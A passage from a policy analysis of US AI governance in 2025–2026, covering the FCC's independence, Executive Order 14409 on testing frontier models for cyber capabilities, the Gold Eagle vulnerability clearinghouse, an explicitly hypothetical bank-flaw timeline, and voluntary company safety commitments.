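At a Senate hearing on 17 December 2025, Democrats accused Carr of pressing broadcasters to take the comedian Jimmy Kimmel off the air (Cappelletti and Sedensky, 2025, *FCC chair claims agency is no longer independent during Senate hearing*). When Senator Ben Ray Luján asked whether the FCC was independent, Carr replied that it "is not formally an independent agency", because its members have no for-cause protection and the president holds all executive power (Dillon, 2025, *What does it mean if the FCC isn’t independent?*). During the hearing, the FCC removed "independent" from the mission statement on its website.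 The CPJ (2025), a press freedom organization, called on the commission to recommit to independence.

Carr was right about the statute, and *Slaughter* strengthened his position six months later. But he treated protection from removal as the only source of an agency's independence. The FCC's members still served fixed terms, the law still limited how many could belong to the same party, and Congress had given the agency's powers to the commission, not the president.

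His answer also helps explain why the power to remove commissioners at will would add little to this order. The threat of dismissal matters when a chairman disagrees with the president, but Carr did not disagree and had raised the idea of preempting state AI laws three months before Trump told him to consider it.

### Using a commission to remove protection

Trump's order uses presidential control over regulators to reduce the states' coverage of AI risks, although the debate about independent regulators often assumes that a president would use more control to cover more risks. If the FCC adopted a valid standard that required AI developers to publish one general statement a year and preempted stricter state laws, states could no longer enforce laws requiring prompt reports of dangerous incidents, and the country would have less information about AI failures.

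The administration has a reasonable argument for national rules. A small developer may struggle to follow many different state laws, and a single strong standard would protect people in states that have no such laws. But the order calls for a "minimally burdensome" framework, so it was not meant to create a strong standard.

State protections can shrink without a court or agency overriding them. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notifying people and, according to the privacy group EPIC, drops many safety and testing requirements. The federal lawsuit was not the only cause. Polis had openly expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, and Colorado had already delayed it once after businesses objected.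 Axios reports that the White House has also contacted legislators in Republican states about their AI bills.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan, whose party takes control of the House in January, called for a version that keeps any state law more protective than the federal one. With a law of this kind, Congress could give a regulator the authority that the FCC lacks, and it would decide openly how much state protection to give up.

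The FCC can reduce its own protections much more easily than it can override state laws. A majority could withdraw the 2024 ruling on AI voices through another declaratory ruling if it gave adequate reasons, and a president could now probably fire members who refused. Since *McLaughlin*, however, a judge hearing a lawsuit over an AI robocall could still conclude that the voice was "artificial" under the 1991 law and make the caller pay.

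## The 2026 frontier-model order and the company accord

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the chairmen of the FCC and the FTC to work on overriding state AI laws. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which addresses the danger that the newest AI models can find and exploit software flaws. He gave tasks to the Treasury, the War Department, Homeland Security and other offices whose heads he can fire, but none to an independent regulator, although he named banks and utilities among the operators that need help. In September six large AI companies signed a separate, voluntary accord with the White House. None of its dated commitments involves a regulator either.

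### Who received a task

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses "shall" for every task. The agencies involved include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and infrastructure companies defend their computers. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which Trump also calls the War Department, and CISA is part of Homeland Security.

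| Task | Who must do it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Defend military and national security systems | Secretary of War and an interagency committee | 2 July 2026 |
| Defend civilian federal systems and help infrastructure operators get security tools | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July 2026 |
| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury secretary, consulting the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | 2 July 2026 |
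| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | Budget director | 2 July 2026 |
| Test frontier models and design a voluntary framework for access to them | Treasury, NSA and CISA, consulting Commerce through NIST | 1 August 2026 |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | 1 August 2026 |
| Give priority to prosecuting hackers who use AI | Attorney General | No date |

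The order's help for infrastructure operators is meant for organizations "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", but the order does not mention the Fed, the FDIC, the OCC or FERC. The Treasury and its partners may coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate" on testing frontier models, so they could invite a regulator but do not have to. The energy secretary, who leads on security for the power industry, has no task in the order. Three days after the order, Trump told the secretary in a separate memorandum to work with industry on the security of data centers.

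One part of the order covers independent regulators' own computer systems. CISA issues binding operational directives to agencies about their own networks, and the federal information security law defines "agency" to include independent regulators. CISA can therefore require the SEC to repair its own servers, but the directives do not cover the brokers that the SEC supervises.

### Testing frontier models

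Section 3 calls for a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Only cyber ability counts, so a model would not qualify for scoring loan applicants unfairly or for being able to help someone design a pathogen.

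The section also calls for a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

- ask whether a model under development meets the threshold
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners
- help to choose those partners, which may include companies that run critical infrastructure

An earlier draft reportedly set a window of up to 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), Trump withdrew that draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors.

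Under section 3(c), section 3 may not be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only section 3, so regulators keep any powers they have under their own statutes. The OCC, for example, could still object to a bank's use of an untested model. Arnold & Porter points out that the order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives.

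The government was already testing models before the order. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements with NIST, a Commerce agency. On 4 August, three days after the order's deadline, leading AI companies agreed to the new framework at the White House. The administration does not plan to publish it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

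Nolan's sources described a framework for closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, if the models are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One source said the officials had not clearly defined either condition. The government would hold submitted models in a high-security environment, where even the developer's staff might have limited access. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

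*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by early October the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Commerce Department managed these reviews, although Trump's order gives it only a consulting role. The public cannot check how the reviews relate to the order's classified tests because the framework is secret.

Secrecy has some justification, since a published list of what each model can break into would help attackers. But officials could publish the threshold and the procedure without revealing test results. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the framework as a "de facto licensing regime". If Thierer is right, the companies have privately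 accepted the kind of requirement that section 3(c) disclaims.

### The gaps that Congress's researchers identified

The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the voluntary design could leave coverage gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if 30 days were too short to find the risks. The reviews since then suggest that participation is less of a problem than it looked, at least among the leading American companies. The criteria probably are too narrow, because the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which both banks and criminals can run on their own computers.

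Whether 30 days is enough depends on the model. Testers can run many automated attacks in a month, but an ability that appears only when users connect the model to other tools may take longer to find.

The Service also noted that the order relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027. It warned that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would make those systems a target. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reports that an intruder got into part of the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network systems in late November. That office does not run the clearinghouse, but the Treasury leads both, so the breach makes the warning more credible.

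### The clearinghouse called Gold Eagle

When an AI model finds hundreds of flaws in widely used software, several organizations may discover the same ones, and nobody may know which to repair first. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent these problems by coordinating the search, confirming that each flaw is real, ranking the flaws and helping to distribute patches.

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July as Gold Eagle, 12 days late. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists its members under the order: the Treasury secretary, the national cyber director, the defense secretary, the NSA's director, the secretary of homeland security and CISA's director. No independent regulator is on the list. By the launch, the clearinghouse had begun collecting and ranking vulnerabilities from many industries, according to Inside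 Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. That help would matter most to small banks and utilities, which have few security staff.

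In response to the order, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asked who would take part in the clearinghouse and how members would share information. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says the launch settled neither question, and that bank regulators might later mention Gold Eagle in their guidance on fixing flaws. Examiners would then hold banks accountable for how they use a clearinghouse in which the examiners' agencies are not guaranteed a place.

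### From a government test to a bank examiner

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, has described the cyber risk from frontier AI as the "most immediate concern". Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once through shared technology. The following example of a flaw in shared technology uses invented dates and assumes that everyone involved cooperates.

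| Date | What happens | Who now knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A developer gives the government access to a new model | The developer and the testers |
| 10 March | Testers find that the model can break into a program that 400 banks use to keep customer accounts | The testers, and the developer if they share the result |
| 12 March | The testers pass the flaw to Gold Eagle | The Treasury, CISA and the other members |
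| 14 March | Gold Eagle alerts the company that makes the program | The software company |
| 31 March | The developer releases the model to trusted partners | Perhaps a few large banks |
| 4 April | The software company issues a patch | All 400 banks, and anyone who studies the patch |

The order does not require the step on 12 March. The NSA and CISA are involved in both the testing and the clearinghouse, so they would probably take it, but nothing in the text obliges them to. Nor does any step bring in a bank examiner, who might hear in one of these ways:

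- **Through the Treasury.** At a House hearing on 1 December, the Comptroller of the Currency, Jonathan Gould, told lawmakers that the OCC, as a Treasury bureau, uses the department's cybersecurity resources to protect its own systems. The same connection could carry a warning about banks' software, and the Fed, the FDIC and the NCUA do not have it.
- **Through the Financial Stability Oversight Council.** The Treasury secretary could tell the heads of the financial regulators at a Council meeting. He would have to decide to do so each time.
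- **From a public notice or a bank.** The examiner could read about the patch when the banks do, or learn of it when a bank asks for advice.
- **After an attack.** Banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that they have had a serious computer incident. A flaw that nobody has yet exploited does not trigger this duty.
- **At the next examination.** This could be a year or more away.

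The delay matters most after 4 April, because criminals can study a patch to work out the flaw it repairs. Suppose 40 of the 400 banks have still not installed it in May. Gold Eagle can warn them, but their participation is voluntary. Their regulators can order them to act, since leaving a known flaw in a system that holds customers' accounts could be an unsafe or unsound practice. However, no rule connects the regulators with the clearinghouse, which has the information.

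A patch fixes only one flaw. To judge how quickly banks should patch in future, an examiner would need to know how good the new model is at finding other flaws, and that assessment may be classified.

FERC has less access to the information than the bank regulators. If the model had broken into software that controls power lines, the utilities would receive the patch, but FERC has no seat in the clearinghouse and would not hear about the flaw there. NERC runs an information-sharing center for the power industry that might pass on a warning. FERC's lack of access would do less harm than the bank regulators', because NERC's standards already require companies to check for new patches on their more important control systems at least every 35 days. But many of the local utilities that Trump wanted to help are too small for those standards or operate only distribution lines, which the standards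 mostly do not cover.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping regulators out of the clearinghouse. In Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, a cybersecurity lawyer warns that a bank that reports its own weaknesses to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Banks that fear punishment will report less, and everyone will learn about flaws later. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this fear by generally forbidding the government from using shared threat information in enforcement actions. Arnold & Porter noted in June that Congress had renewed the law only until 30 September 2026, so reports made after that date are protected only if Congress renewed it again.

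The argument is weaker when the information comes from government tests, as in this example. An early warning to examiners would not discourage banks from reporting, because no bank supplied the information. The president could require that warning by adding one sentence to the order telling the Treasury secretary to notify the regulators. He would not need the power to fire commissioners, because he can already fire the Treasury secretary.

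### The demand that Anthropic suspend a model

Besides seeking voluntary cooperation, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, which does not identify the legal basis for the demand. Section 3 of Trump's order is unlikely to be the basis, since it sets up a voluntary process and disclaims any licensing power. The president would need authority from a statute or the Constitution.

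Two statutes are plausible candidates. Export control law lets the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and a company that cannot separate its foreign users from its American ones might have to suspend access for everyone. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president some power over private industry for national defense, and President Biden used it in his 2023 order to require developers to report on their most powerful models. Neither law depends on an independent regulator, so if the administration used one of them, it could act on a dangerous model without involving any commission.

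### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summit with technology executives, the White House announced an accord on AI safety. Six companies have signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which agreed to government testing in May, has not signed. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out these deadlines.

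| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

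The promises remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every December deadline by appointing a team, signing a contract and publishing a timetable. The January standards are more demanding, but each company writes its own. None of the commitments requires a company to share an audit with a regulator, so a bank examiner might never see an auditor's finding about a model that hundreds of banks use.

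The accord's defenders think it has more force than it appears to. Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management and is a vice chair of the task force, told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to boards have serious implications under securities law, comparable to traditional government oversight. He has a point, because directors who receive a written warning can't claim ignorance if the company then misleads its investors.

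But securities law punishes deception, and a company that honestly tells investors its model can break into banking software has not deceived them. The law also protects people who buy the company's shares, while the victims of an attack would be banks and their customers. And if audits matter because of securities law, their force depends partly on the SEC, which is the government's main enforcer of that law and has most of its seats empty.

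### Has Trump ordered any regulator to act on AI risk since *Slaughter*?

None of the AI measures that the White House announced between the *Slaughter* ruling on 29 June 2026 and early December appears to order an independent regulator to act on AI risk. The August framework is an agreement with developers, and the September accord is a set of company promises. Trump also signed an executive order on the day of the accord, but its purpose was to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order covers federal agencies' official documents and communications. The NRC and the OCC were using the new term within weeks, so the order did reach independent regulators.

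Trump has come closest to giving a regulator a role with the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force he announced on 4 October. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. Stan lists Ferguson as one of three vice chairs under Clayton. Other members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries. Ferguson can advise the president there, but the FTC itself has no task. Ruberry and Stan name no members from the Fed, the FDIC, the SEC or FERC.

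The mandate gap in the June order and the company accord is largely a policy choice, since the administration apparently preferred security agencies and voluntary agreements with companies. Legal doubt does not explain why the order omits regulators. When Trump signed it, four weeks before the ruling, he had already used "shall" in instructions to the NRC in 2025 and to the chairmen of the FCC and the FTC, and he had fired commissioners whom statutes protected. Nothing prevented him from giving a task to the Comptroller of the Currency, who has no express protection from removal. He still added no regulators after the ruling, when he had even less reason to hesitate.

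The choice to have the NSA judge the models may be partly practical, since the NSA knows far more about breaking into computers than the FDIC does and can handle classified tests. But that doesn't explain why the regulators have no guaranteed way to hear about flaws in the software of the institutions they supervise.

Five months is also a short time, and the administration may still give regulators a role. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and on what the federal government should be responsible for, so its report is due in February 2027. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a study of AI risks that covers critical infrastructure, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Kupor planned to consult the energy and financial industries, and told Curi that AI regulation might end up divided among federal agencies.
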